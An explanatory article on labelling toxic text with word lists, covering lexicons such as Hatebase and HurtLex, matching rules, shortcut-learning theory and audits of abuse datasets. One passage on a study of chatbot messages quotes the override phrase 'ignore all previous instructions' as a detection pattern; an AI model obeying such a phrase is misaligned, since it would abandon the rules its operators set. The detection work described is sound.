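# Labelling toxic text with word lists, and what classifiers learn from it

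## How word lists are used to label toxic text

Toxic-text detection is the automatic sorting of comments, chat messages and web pages into abusive and non-abusive. Social media companies use it to moderate posts, game publishers use it to police chat, and language model developers use it to clean the text their models train on. The usual tool is a text classifier, a program that labels a piece of text as, for example, "toxic" or "harmless", often with a score between 0 and 1. A modern classifier learns its rules from training data, a large set of texts that already have labels, rather than having them written by hand. Its developers then check it on test data, which are labelled texts held back from training.

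People can label each text by reading and judging it, which gives a human label. A far cheaper method is to match the text against a lexicon, a list of words or phrases that count as signs of toxicity, and mark any text that contains one as toxic. Some of the resulting labels are wrong, because listed words have harmless uses and plenty of abuse contains no listed word. A classifier trained on such labels can score well by learning the list. The presence of a listed word is then what researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label stands for.

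### Toxic, offensive, abusive, hateful

"Toxic" is the broadest of the terms. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) uses it as an umbrella term for hate speech, bullying, sexism, obscenity and more. The paper adopts a definition in which toxic language is so rude or unreasonable that it will probably drive someone out of the discussion. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study in which Claude models graded comments from news sites, used nearly the same test in its prompt, which defined a "toxic" comment as somewhat likely to make the reader leave and a "very toxic" comment as very likely to do so.

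Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, distinguish offensive, abusive and hateful language. Offensive language depends on the words used and how the recipient feels about them. Abusive language also involves intent or a target. Hateful language is abuse that attacks a group, or a person as a member of one, over a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The distinction matters for word lists because a word list alone can compete with trained models at finding offensive language, while abuse depends less on vocabulary. Annotators, the people who label texts for a dataset, often fail to separate the categories. In one large crowd-labelled dataset, the "abusive" and "offensive" labels were so similar that its creators merged them.

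Precision and recall measure how well a classifier does. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. *The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) ran a classifier over 101.5 million comments on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the classifier flagged about 756,000. Two raters read 600 of the flagged comments and judged 532 to be toxic, a precision of about 89%. This check doesn't measure recall, which would also require reading comments that the classifier didn't flag.

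The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, where a plain average would give 0.5. Many papers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so that a small toxic class counts as much as a large harmless one. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because, if 3% of texts are toxic, a classifier that flags nothing is right 97% of the time. Other studies report the false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags), the miss rate (the share of abusive texts that it fails to flag) or the AUC (the chance that it scores a random abusive text above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing).

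### The lists

Four lists turn up again and again in this literature, and their makers had quite different purposes.

Hatebase began as a monitoring project. The Sentinel Project's *hate in every language we need your help* (2018) dates its launch to 2013 and counts more than 1,100 terms in 90 languages five years later. Hatebase's *What qualifies as hate speech?* requires an entry to characterise a specific group of people in a malignant or subjective way and to be in common use. Hatebase answered the objection that hate speech depends more on context than on vocabulary by calling vocabulary "low-hanging fruit" and saying that a broader view would come later. It retired the service in 2022 and left the site up as an archive. Researchers still use copies of the list, which differ in size. Yin and Zubiaga matched against 1,532 slurs, *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) gives the size as 1,565,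 and Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, give 2,589. One of the entries is "India", which almost always refers to the country.

Bassignana, Basile and Patti built the HurtLex word list, described in *Hurtlex*, from a catalogue of Italian "words to hurt" that the linguist Tullio De Mauro had compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance. They reduced the catalogue to 1,072 dictionary forms in 17 categories, including animals, plants and occupations, and used a multilingual dictionary to extend it to 53 languages. A strict version keeps only the offensive senses of words. An inclusive version adds words that become insults by metaphor or that have negative connotations, such as "criminal". Some words are difficult to handle because they have both harmless and offensive senses, such as the Italian *finocchio*, which means fennel but is also an insult for gay men. When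 Bassignana and colleagues checked the list against about 6,000 Italian tweets on immigration and ethnic minorities, the words for "terrorism", "thief" and "stealing" became much rarer as the tweets became more aggressive, offensive or hateful, the opposite of what one would expect from a list of hurtful words.

The No Swearing dictionary is a website that lists English swear words. Kwon and Gruzd (2017), in *Interpersonal Swearing Dictionary*, used it as a source for their own dictionary. Yin and Zubiaga took 298 general swear words from it, excluding those that Hatebase listed as slurs.

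The picture agency Shutterstock wrote the fourth list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), to keep embarrassing terms out of its search suggestions, not to detect abuse. It chose words it wouldn't want to suggest that people look at, so a word can be on the list without being a sign of hostility to anyone. The English part has 403 words by the count in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024). The list has since been used elsewhere, most prominently in the filter for C4, a web corpus for training language models. *LDNOOBW V2*, a volunteer successor that merges many such lists, has grown to over 50,000 words in 75 languages.

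### Matching

The text that a word list labels as toxic depends partly on the matching rule. Whole-word matching splits the text into words and looks each one up. It is predictable, but an entry "idiot" will not match "idiots" or "id1ot". Matching on stems or dictionary forms catches the plural. Bassignana and colleagues also require the part of speech to agree, so that a noun entry does not match a verb with the same spelling. Substring matching looks for an entry's letters anywhere, even inside a longer word. It finds run-together insults, but it also finds "hell" in "shell" and "hello".

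No word-list rule works well when people try to evade it. In 2012, Sood, Antin and Churchill reported in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* that list-based systems had very poor recall because users disguised, misspelled and partly censored their swear words.

Careful matching does not make a word list precise if the listed words have other uses. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran a lexicon over 1.5 million messages to chatbots in search of hostility towards the chatbot itself. Their patterns respect word boundaries and allow for different endings. In most categories they also ignore matches in the middle of a long message, where pasted text tends to sit. A language model then judged samples of the flagged messages, and found only 11.5% of the profanity matches and 1.3% of the identity-hate matches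 to be genuine. A general check for toxicity would have given higher figures, since this one counted swearing in a story or a quotation as an error. But in the same audit, the figure was 82.4% for phrases like "ignore all previous instructions", which people use to talk a chatbot out of its rules and which have far fewer innocent uses than swear words.

### Three ways a list shapes a dataset

The most direct way to label toxic text with a word list is lexicon labelling, in which a program marks a text as toxic if it contains a listed word, and no person judges it. The label therefore depends only on the words in the text.

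In keyword sampling, the list is used only to select texts for the dataset, and people label them afterwards. The survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) describes this as the main use of lexicons in the field. For example, *PejorativITy* (2024) chose 24 Italian words that have both a neutral sense and a use as an insult to women, and collected 50 tweets for each, 1,200 in all. It selected the tweets to balance insulting and neutral uses, so that the presence of a listed word would not reveal the label. But every tweet contains a listed word, so a classifier trained only on this dataset will never see misogyny expressed without one. Rare abuse can also be found without keywords. *ToxiFrench* (2025) used records of banned users and deleted posts to decide which French forum comments its annotators should read first.

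Particular words can also influence annotators, who may mark a text as abusive because it contains a slur, without consulting any written list.

Lexicon labelling assigns labels from a word list alone, without human judgement. Much of the published evidence, however, concerns keyword sampling and the habits of annotators, since the best-known research datasets carry human labels. Applying this evidence to lexicon labelling requires some care, because a person who labels a tweet sampled for a listed word can still decide that the tweet isn't toxic.

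### Lexicon labelling in practice

The fullest worked example is *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (2018), by Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues at Amazon. They wanted a classifier for what people say to chatbots but had little labelled data. They worked from a blacklist of more than 800 words, which they describe "both as a dataset and a model", and some 5,000 Reddit forums.

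They began by ranking the forums by the share of blacklisted words in their text. They labelled comments from the 144 forums above 1% "sensitive" and comments from the 2,802 forums below 0.2% harmless. At this stage a comment's label depended only on its forum, so a polite remark in a forum with many blacklisted words counted as sensitive.

Khatri and colleagues next selected individual comments. They trained a helper classifier on Wikipedia comments with human labels, then took 10 million positives from the worst forums: 7 million that the helper scored above 0.8 and 3 million that contained a blacklisted word. They took 10 million negatives from the mildest forums, choosing comments that the helper scored below 0.3 and that contained no blacklisted word. Every comment in the dataset with a blacklisted word is therefore labelled "sensitive", so a classifier can predict the label of those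 comments from that word alone.

Still, the final classifier did more than repeat the list. On human-labelled chatbot conversations, it reached an F1 of 95.5%, against roughly 75% for classifiers trained on human-labelled tweets or Wikipedia comments. The blacklist alone had high precision but poor recall on the same conversations. The helper probably accounts for part of the final classifier's performance, since it passed on human judgements about comments that no list would have caught. The overall F1 does not separately measure how the classifier handled harmless sentences containing a listed word, and its training data included no correctly labelled examples of these.

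Märtens and colleagues (2015) relied on lexicon categories to annotate chat from the online game *Dota 2*. *CONDA* (Weld, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a later dataset from the same game, has both word-list labels and human labels, so the two can be compared directly. Weld, Huang and colleagues labelled single words by machine, putting each word in lower case, stripping the punctuation and looking for an exact match in a toxicity lexicon merged from several others. Experienced players then labelled all 44,869 messages by hand, with the earlier conversation in view. The two sets of labels differ in both directions. The lexicon labels mark "wtf" as toxic 331 times in messages that the players put in the residual class, which is for messages that are neither toxic nor a call for some action. "Ez", short for "easy", is on no list of swear words, but the players took it as a sneer at the losing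 side, and it occurs 1,932 times in the messages they marked as implicitly toxic.

Builders of language models use lexicon labels to remove text from their training data. For *WanJuan-CC*, an English web corpus from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tagged documents with a blocklist of 36,289 words and another of about 13 million web domains, then deleted the tagged documents. They knew that word matching deletes too much, so they tried to leave out words likely to flag harmless text. They added two trained classifiers, one for toxicity and one for pornography, to catch what the blocklists missed. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose maker dropped every document containing a listed word and knowingly kept ambiguous terms on the list, such as *zak*, which is an insult but also the ordinary word for a bag. No toxicity classifier learns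 from the labels in either case.

### Why people do it

Abuse is rare. It makes up at most 3% of tweets, according to Garg and colleagues, and the classifier in *The Landscape of Toxicity* flagged 0.74% of GitHub comments. At that rate, an annotator would have to read about 135,000 random comments to find 1,000 toxic ones. A word list finds candidates in seconds and can label 20 million comments as easily as 20,000. It also spares people from reading abuse all day, which is unpleasant and can be harmful.

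Cost is now a weaker reason to use a word list, because language models can label text at a scale that used to require one. For *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a small Claude model graded all of the roughly 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments. But a word list is still cheaper, runs anywhere, and lets anyone see exactly why it flagged a text.

### The four cases

A text may or may not contain a listed word, and it may or may not be abusive, which gives four combinations. The table, adapted from a grid by Yin and Zubiaga, shows them for a list whose only entry is "idiot". Lexicon labels are right in two of the cells and wrong in the other two, harmless keyword use and implicit abuse. Harmless keyword use also includes quotations, emphatic swearing and reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of the target group use among themselves with pride or affection). Abuse counts as "implicit" here if it contains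 no listed word, so even a blunt insult is implicit if the list lacks it.

| | Abusive | Not abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **Listed word present** | Explicit abuse: "Go away, you idiot." Lexicon label: toxic (right) | Harmless keyword use: "I felt like an idiot when I found the keys in my own pocket." Lexicon label: toxic (wrong) |
| **Listed word absent** | Implicit abuse: "Every meeting goes better when you stay at home." Lexicon label: harmless (wrong) | Ordinary text: "The meeting starts at nine." Lexicon label: harmless (right) |

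## What theory says a classifier can learn from such labels

Anyone who has the word list can predict a text's lexicon label exactly, even though the label may be wrong about whether the text is abusive. Human labels cannot be predicted with this certainty. Most of what can be said in theory about lexicon labelling follows from this difference.

### The best predictor of the label is the list

Write x for a text and L(x) for its lexicon label:

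L(x) = 1 if x contains at least one listed word, and L(x) = 0 otherwise.

Training on these labels pushes a classifier towards reproducing L, which predicts them without error. Once the classifier has detected a listed word, the comment's tone, target and context add no information about the label. Even a simple bag-of-words classifier, which adds up a weight for each word and ignores word order, can reproduce L with a large positive weight on each listed word and zero on all the others. Removing an ambiguous term from the list changes some labels, but the best predictor of the new labels is then the shorter list.

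Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments are abusive, and the list matches 600 of the abusive comments and 400 of the harmless ones. The table compares three classifiers on these comments, with precision and recall measured against human labels.

| Classifier | Accuracy on lexicon labels | Accuracy on human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the list | 100% | 92% | 60% | 60% |
| Detects abuse perfectly | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
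| Flags nothing | 90% | 90% | undefined | 0% |

The copy of the list classifies about 600 abusive and 8,600 harmless comments correctly, so its 92% accuracy is only two points better than flagging nothing. On test data labelled with the list, it scores 100%. A perfect abuse detector would score eight points lower on the same test, because it would disagree with the list about 400 harmless comments that contain a listed word and 400 abusive comments that don't. High accuracy on such a test set therefore shows that a classifier has learned the matching rule, and a developer who picks the highest-scoring model will pick the copy.

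This is an extreme case of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fit only the training data. Others also work on new data drawn in the same way, and these include both shortcuts and the intended rule. Only data drawn in a different way can separate the two. In the paper's toy example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. All the stars in training are in the top right or bottom left corner, and all the moons are in the other two. The network learns position instead of shape, so it does very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes move. A network that had learned shape would have scored just as well on the pictures with the same layout. With lexicon labels, the intended rule scores worse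 than the shortcut even on test data drawn the same way as the training data, so that test favours the wrong model.

Research on mental-health text partly tests the claim that the source of the labels determines which features help. Hassan (2026), in *The Divergence Hypothesis*, scored classifiers on two sets of tweets from one corpus. People had labelled one set for signs of distress, and the other was labelled automatically, based on whether the author had reported a psychiatric diagnosis. Adding word-fragment features to writing-style features lowered macro F1 from 0.701 to 0.617 on the human labels and raised it from 0.504 to 0.567 on the automatic ones. The comparison is imperfect because stress keywords had been removed from the human-labelled tweets. On automatically labelled Reddit posts, the extra features lowered the score slightly. Neither set of automatic labels came purely from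 matching words.

### Random errors and errors tied to a word

The lexicon labels in the example are wrong for 800 of 10,000 comments, or 8%. A classifier can cope with far more error than that if the errors are random. Let p be the probability that a comment is abusive given its text, and suppose that each label flips with the same probability e, whatever the comment contains. Then

P(label says toxic | text) = (1 − e)·p + e·(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)·p.

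If e is below one half, this expression is above one half exactly when p is. The classifier that makes the fewest errors on the flipped labels therefore also makes the fewest on the true labels. With e = 0.08, a comment that is certainly abusive still has a 92% chance of a "toxic" label, and a certainly harmless one has an 8% chance. Given enough similar comments, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. Noise of this kind increases the amount of data a classifier needs without changing what it should learn.

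A word list gives the same comment the same label every time, so its errors don't average out over repeated examples. A list containing "idiot" always labels "I felt like an idiot when I found the keys in my own pocket" as toxic, along with every similar comment that contains the word. The chance of an error is 1 for that comment and 0 for "Go away, you idiot". *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) makes this point about rule-based labels in general. Because both the rule and the truth are fixed functions of the text, no separate random process corrupts the labels, and the standard models of label noise don't fit. In practice, *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art* (Dong, Wang and Shang, 2023) found that a classifier's confidence stayed informative when labels were flipped at random, but not when word matching caused errors at the same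 rate.

Collecting more data does not help if the method of collection stays the same. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, show this with a simple model of biased sampling. They start from a pool in which a given word occurs equally often with both labels. A collector draws examples from the pool, and whenever the word turns up with label 0, throws the example away with probability r. In the resulting dataset,

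P(label = 1 | word) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 this is one half, with r = 0.5 it is two thirds, and with r = 1 the word predicts the label perfectly. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the underlying value. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of how human bias affects a dataset, and don't claim that people really work this way. Lexicon labelling produces the same result as r = 1, but does so by keeping all the comments and overwriting the labels.

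Weaker correlations also affect classifiers. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the 50 words most strongly correlated with each answer in the training data with the 50 least correlated with it. The model's average probability for the answer differed by 8 to 15 percentage points between the two groups. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the figures may not apply to full sentences.

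### A listed word is still evidence

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label, and that every such correlation is spurious. Their example is "amazing", which usually appears in favourable film reviews but can also appear in sarcastic ones or after "not". They concede that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for reviews, but they are concerned with whether a machine understands how the words combine.

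Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost every word would fail this standard. He builds a small grammar for restaurant reviews, with sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". For every part of the sentence to be uninformative on its own, reviewers must like pizza and sushi equally, and must use a negated verb in exactly half of both the positive and the negative reviews. Real text is never this balanced. Eisenstein therefore asks instead whether the true label would change if someone changed the word. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" predicts praise, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment, whereas replacing "delicious" with "greasy" reverses it. A classifier that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews by people with other tastes, while "delicious" is likely to remain useful. This test requires someone who knows the subject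 well enough to say which changes matter, since correlations alone can't show that.

Word lists contain both words that are irrelevant to the label and words that the label partly depends on. "India", a Hatebase entry, behaves like "pizza". Even if a dataset links it with abuse, replacing it with another country will usually leave the human label unchanged. "Idiot" often behaves like "delicious", since replacing it with "dentist" in "Your brother is an idiot" removes the abuse. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) draws the same distinction and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. It is also a mistake for a classifier to ignore words of the second kind altogether.

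In the 10,000 comments, a match raises the probability of abuse from 10% to 60%, and the absence of a match lowers it to 4.4%. Lexicon labels round these probabilities to 100% and zero, so a classifier that reproduced the labels would lose that information. A good classifier would treat a listed word as evidence of abuse that the rest of the comment could outweigh.

### Hiding the listed word

To learn anything from the rest of the comment, a classifier must be unable to copy the list. Suppose the developers delete every listed word from the training texts but keep the labels. The classifier now has to predict, from what remains, whether a listed word used to be there. Let q be the probability that a comment is abusive given the rest of its text. Then

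P(match | rest) = P(match | abusive, rest)·q + P(match | harmless, rest)·(1 − q).

This holds for any data. The next step needs an assumption, namely that once the true class is known, the rest of the comment carries no further information about whether there was a match. The two conditional probabilities are then constants. The list matches 600 of the 1,000 abusive comments, so a = 0.6, and 400 of the 9,000 harmless ones, so b = 0.044. The equation becomes

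P(match | rest) = a·q + b·(1 − q) = 0.044 + 0.556·q.

The right-hand side rises with q, so a classifier that correctly learns the chance of a word match also ranks comments correctly by their chance of being abusive, even though its training labels record only word matches. If the rest of the comment always reveals the true class, the classifier's scores take two values, 0.6 for abuse and 0.044 for everything else. Any cut-off between them then classifies every comment correctly, although 800 of the training labels were wrong.

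The scores do need a new cut-off, because a comment with an even chance of being abusive scores only 0.32. The usual cut-off of 0.5 would flag only comments with q above 0.82. A developer who didn't know a and b could still trust the ranking. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, for labels that are wrong at random within each class, at a rate that can differ between classes. Under that condition, a learner can optimise the AUC, or the average of the false-positive rate and the miss rate, without knowing how often the labels are wrong. If the listed words occurred only in abuse, b would be zero. The comments labelled toxic would then all be abusive, and the rest would be a mix of abusive and non-abusive comments, a case the same framework covers.

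The derivation is older than any of these papers. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied examples that come in two parts, or "views", such as the words on a web page and the words in links that point to it. In co-training, a classifier for each view labels new examples for the other to learn from. Blum and Mitchell prove that a weak rule based on one view can train an accurate classifier on the other, under several conditions:

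- The second view must be enough to determine the class.
- The classifier's family of rules must be learnable from labels with random errors.
- The two views must be independent given the class.
- The weak rule must fire reasonably often and do better than the base rate when it does.

If the listed word is the first view and the rest of the comment is the second, their formulas give error rates of 0.4 for abusive comments and 0.044 for harmless ones. These rates equal 1 − a and b above, respectively.

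The two error rates must add up to less than 1, which means that a must be larger than b. The proof reduces the problem to random flips at a single rate. In the example, a learner would randomly change about 26% of the "harmless" labels to "toxic". Abusive and harmless comments would then each have wrong labels 29.5% of the time. Because this single rate is below one half, the earlier result applies.

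Blum and Mitchell tried co-training on 1,051 university web pages to find course home pages. Starting from 12 labelled pages, co-training cut the combined classifier's error rate from 11.1% to 5.0%. This result comes from one dataset and one task, and they doubted that independence was realistic. They noted that if it held exactly, the unlabelled pages alone would almost determine the right classification.

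### Why implicit abuse breaks the assumption

For abusive comments, independence means that comments with a listed word look just like those without one once the word is removed, which is usually false. "Go away, you ___" is very likely to end in an insult, while remarks like "Every meeting goes better when you stay at home" seldom contain one. The chance that an abusive comment contains a listed word therefore depends on the rest of the comment, and the constant a has to become a function of that text.

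This can reverse the ranking. For example, a type of veiled insult might be abusive 90% of the time but contain a listed word in only 5% of the abusive cases. With b still at 0.044, its score is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.044 × 0.1, or about 0.05. An ordinary comment with a 5% chance of being abusive, for which the original a and b hold, scores about 0.07. The classifier therefore ranks the veiled insult below the ordinary comment, even though it correctly estimates how often each contains a listed word.

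Harmless uses of listed words cause the opposite error. People who write "I felt like an ___ when I found the keys" very often fill the gap with a listed word. If 80% of such comments contained one, they would score close to 0.8, above the 0.6 that the formula gives to text that is certainly abusive. Deleting the word doesn't fully solve this, because a capable language model can often predict it from the surrounding text. A stronger model can therefore come closer to reproducing the list's labels even when the listed words have been deleted.

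### Correcting labels through similar texts

Lang and colleagues replace independence with a weaker condition about similar texts, which they call neighbours. Neighbours can be defined in any way, but paraphrases are the natural choice for text. Suppose that many mislabelled texts have correctly labelled neighbours, and that the classifier usually gives neighbours the same answer. The classifier then can't reproduce a wrong label without also getting correctly labelled neighbours wrong, so the training objective favours the correct answer.

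The formal condition is called expansion. Any sizeable group of correctly labelled texts that the classifier could get right must have neighbours among the mislabelled ones. If the group makes up some share of the correctly labelled texts, its neighbours must make up more than c times that share of the mislabelled texts. For texts of one true class, let α be the share that the rule labels wrongly, d the share on which the classifier disagrees with the rule, and u the share for which at least one neighbour gets a different answer from the classifier. Lang and colleagues prove that

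true error ≤ d + α·(1 − 1.5c) + 2α·u / (1 − 2α).

Without expansion, the true error can only be bounded by d + α. With c = 1 and u = 0, the bound falls to d − α/2, so a classifier that disagrees with the labels exactly as often as they are wrong (d = α) makes at most half as many errors as the labels do. The theorem requires α to be below one half and d and u together to be fairly small. A classifier that copies the word list fails the requirement on d and u, because a paraphrase that drops the listed word changes its prediction, which makes u large.

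The type of classifier therefore matters, as Lang and colleagues show with film reviews. Their rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A bag-of-words classifier can fit these labels perfectly by learning the two words, but is then useless on reviews that contain neither. They instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Among the negative reviews that had a label, the rule got 11% wrong and the classifier at most 4% in any of five training runs. Among the positive ones, the rule got 33% wrong and the classifier as many as 35%. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, and the bound correctly indicated that the classifier would improve on only the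 negative labels. On reviews without a label, the classifier's error was at most 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

Toxicity lists are a harder case than the film rule. The film rule leaves a review unlabelled when it has no evidence, whereas lexicon labelling marks every unmatched comment as harmless, so implicit abuse enters training with the wrong label. The condition on α also applies to each class separately. The list in the example misses 40% of abusive comments, which narrowly meets the condition, but the theorem would not cover a list that missed more than half, however rarely it matched harmless text. Chat messages are also much shorter than film reviews, so they give a classifier less evidence besides the listed word.

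*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this analysis and traces the improvement to "overlap" examples, which contain both a pattern that the weak labeller can detect and a harder one that only the stronger model can learn. For instance, a word list would correctly label "Every meeting goes better when you stay at home, idiot" as toxic because it contains "idiot", and the classifier could learn the veiled insult from the rest of the comment. If a kind of veiled insult never occurs beside a listed word, the classifier gets no overlap examples of it, and the word list labels every instance "harmless".

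## What audits of abusive-language datasets find

When people have labelled a dataset by hand, a researcher can run a word list over the same texts and count how often its labels differ from the human labels. The differences show which of the word list's labels would have been wrong.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, used a word list to choose the texts for their dataset. They searched Twitter for Hatebase terms, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found, and drew about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term from the resulting 85.4 million. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. Of the 24,802 tweets with a majority label, the workers judged 5% hateful and 76% offensive. They unanimously judged only 1.3% hateful. The released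 file, which later studies use, differs slightly, with 1,430 hateful tweets among 24,783 (5.8%).

Lexicon labelling would have been wrong about 19 times out of 20 if it had marked all these tweets as hate speech, but right more than four times out of five if it had marked them all as at least offensive. Some of the harmless tweets were included only because Hatebase lists words like "bird" and "charlie".

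The workers had instructions to consider context and not to treat any word, however offensive, as proof of hate speech. Some seem to have reacted to single words anyway. They labelled a tweet asking why nobody boycotted the "racist" team name "Redskins" as hate speech, and Davidson and colleagues suspect they skimmed it. They also tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive.

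A classifier trained on these labels reached an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61. Most of the hateful tweets it classified as harmless contained no slurs or curse words. It also classified as hateful a tweet praising a film for casting an openly queer actor, probably because of the words "gay" and "queer".

### Harmless words that predict abuse

Keyword sampling can also tie the abusive label to a topic. In 2016 Waseem and Hovy published a widely used dataset of racist and sexist tweets, collected by searching for 17 terms. Many of the tweets were about women as football commentators. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) ranked the words in this dataset by how strongly they were associated with abuse, and the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". In the same ranking for the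 Founta dataset, a large 2018 collection that combines a random sample of tweets with others selected as likely to be abusive, the top ten were all insults, slurs or swear words.

Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a simple text classifier, on the Waseem data and ran it on 500 new tweets containing "football" or "sport". It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive.

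They then deleted 25 topic words they judged unrelated to abuse, about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The classifier's macro F1 on held-out tweets from the same dataset fell from 0.805 to 0.747. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.763. Some of the remaining score may come from another shortcut. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising their style or favourite subjects.

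On five other datasets, the classifier trained on the Waseem data scored only 0.53 to 0.62. Training on the Founta data gave much better results elsewhere, with 0.85 on a set of Wikipedia comments compared with 0.87 on the Founta data. Wiegand and colleagues convincingly conclude that biased sampling had inflated the score on the Waseem data. The good Founta result is harder to interpret. By their count, about three quarters of the abusive texts in both the Founta and Wikipedia data contain an abusive word, compared with 44% in the Waseem data, so a classifier that had learned only a list of common insults would do well on both.

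### Keyword intensity and keyword dependency

Yin and Zubiaga distinguished keyword intensity, which is the share of a dataset's texts that contain a listed word, from keyword dependency, which is how strongly the presence of such a word predicts the label. They matched their 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words against the Davidson and Founta datasets and AbuseEval, an expert relabelling of the tweets in an earlier dataset, OLID. OLID's creators had searched mostly for phrases that are harmless in themselves, such as "you are" and "gun control". A listed word occurs in 24,563 of the 24,783 Davidson texts, 31,945 of the 99,996 Founta texts and 2,054 of the 14,100 AbuseEval texts.

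To measure dependency, Yin and Zubiaga sorted the texts into abusive (which includes hateful), offensive and normal, and calculated a chi-squared statistic. This compares the observed counts with those expected if listed words and labels were unrelated. The values are 619 for Davidson, 57,343 for Founta and 1,831 for AbuseEval. Chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of texts, however, so a large dataset gets a high value even if the association is modest. Cramér's V removes the effect of size and runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). When one of the two variables has only two values, as here, the formula is

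V = √(χ² / n),

where n is the number of texts. For Founta this gives √(57,343 / 99,996), or about 0.76.

The table also shows the word list's precision and recall as a classifier, calculated from Yin and Zubiaga's counts against the human labels for two targets.

| Dataset | Texts with a listed word | Cramér's V | Target: offensive or abusive (precision / recall) | Target: abusive only (precision / recall) |
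|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 99.1% | 0.16 | 84% / 99.8% | 6% / 98% |
| Founta | 31.9% | 0.76 | 83% / 82% | 8% / 54% |
| AbuseEval | 14.6% | 0.36 | 72% / 32% | 37% / 26% |

The near-perfect recall on the Davidson data means little, because Davidson and colleagues collected only tweets with Hatebase terms. In AbuseEval, where the search terms were milder, the list misses about three quarters of the abuse. A longer list would catch some of what this one misses, and entries like "India" cause some of the false alarms, so these figures reflect this particular list as much as the datasets.

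Yin and Zubiaga attribute much of the difference in dependency to the annotation instructions. The Davidson workers had a detailed definition and a warning against judging by single words. The Founta workers began with brief definitions of overlapping categories, which the organisers revised as the labels came in. The AbuseEval experts followed a decision tree. Yin and Zubiaga compare two tweets that use the n-word in a friendly way. The Founta workers labelled one hateful, and the Davidson workers labelled the other offensive.

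Detailed instructions may well help, but Davidson's low V is poor evidence that they do. Only 220 of its tweets lack a listed word, so the presence of a word can explain very little of the variation in the labels. Even if the workers had judged all 220 harmless, V would have reached only 0.21. The tweets that do contain a listed word are more informative. The workers judged similar shares of these harmless, 16% in the Davidson data and 17% in the Founta data. The Davidson workers called a smaller share hateful (5.7% against 8.4%), which is consistent with their instructions. But the two datasets contain different mixtures of words, and Founta's creators had partly selected tweets for negative sentiment, so the difference may have other causes. Yin and Zubiaga didn't test different instructions on the same tweets.

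### Classifiers trained on the three datasets

Yin and Zubiaga then trained BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, to sort texts into the three classes. The table gives its macro F1 on each dataset, averaged over eight training runs.

| Tested on | Trained on Founta | Trained on Davidson | Trained on AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 0.738 | 0.633 | 0.582 |
| Davidson | 0.582 | 0.752 | 0.466 |
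| AbuseEval | 0.544 | 0.477 | 0.634 |

The classifier did worse on every dataset it had not trained on. Training on two datasets and testing on the third helped a little on AbuseEval (0.571) and Founta (0.640), but not on Davidson (0.577).

BERT's errors varied with whether a test text contained a listed word. On all three datasets, it strongly tended to call a text normal if it contained no listed word, so it missed a lot of implicit abuse. It also flagged harmless texts that contained listed words, though less readily than it missed implicit abuse. When abuse did contain a listed word, BERT often mistook it for merely offensive language, especially on the Davidson data, where offensive tweets far outnumber hateful ones.

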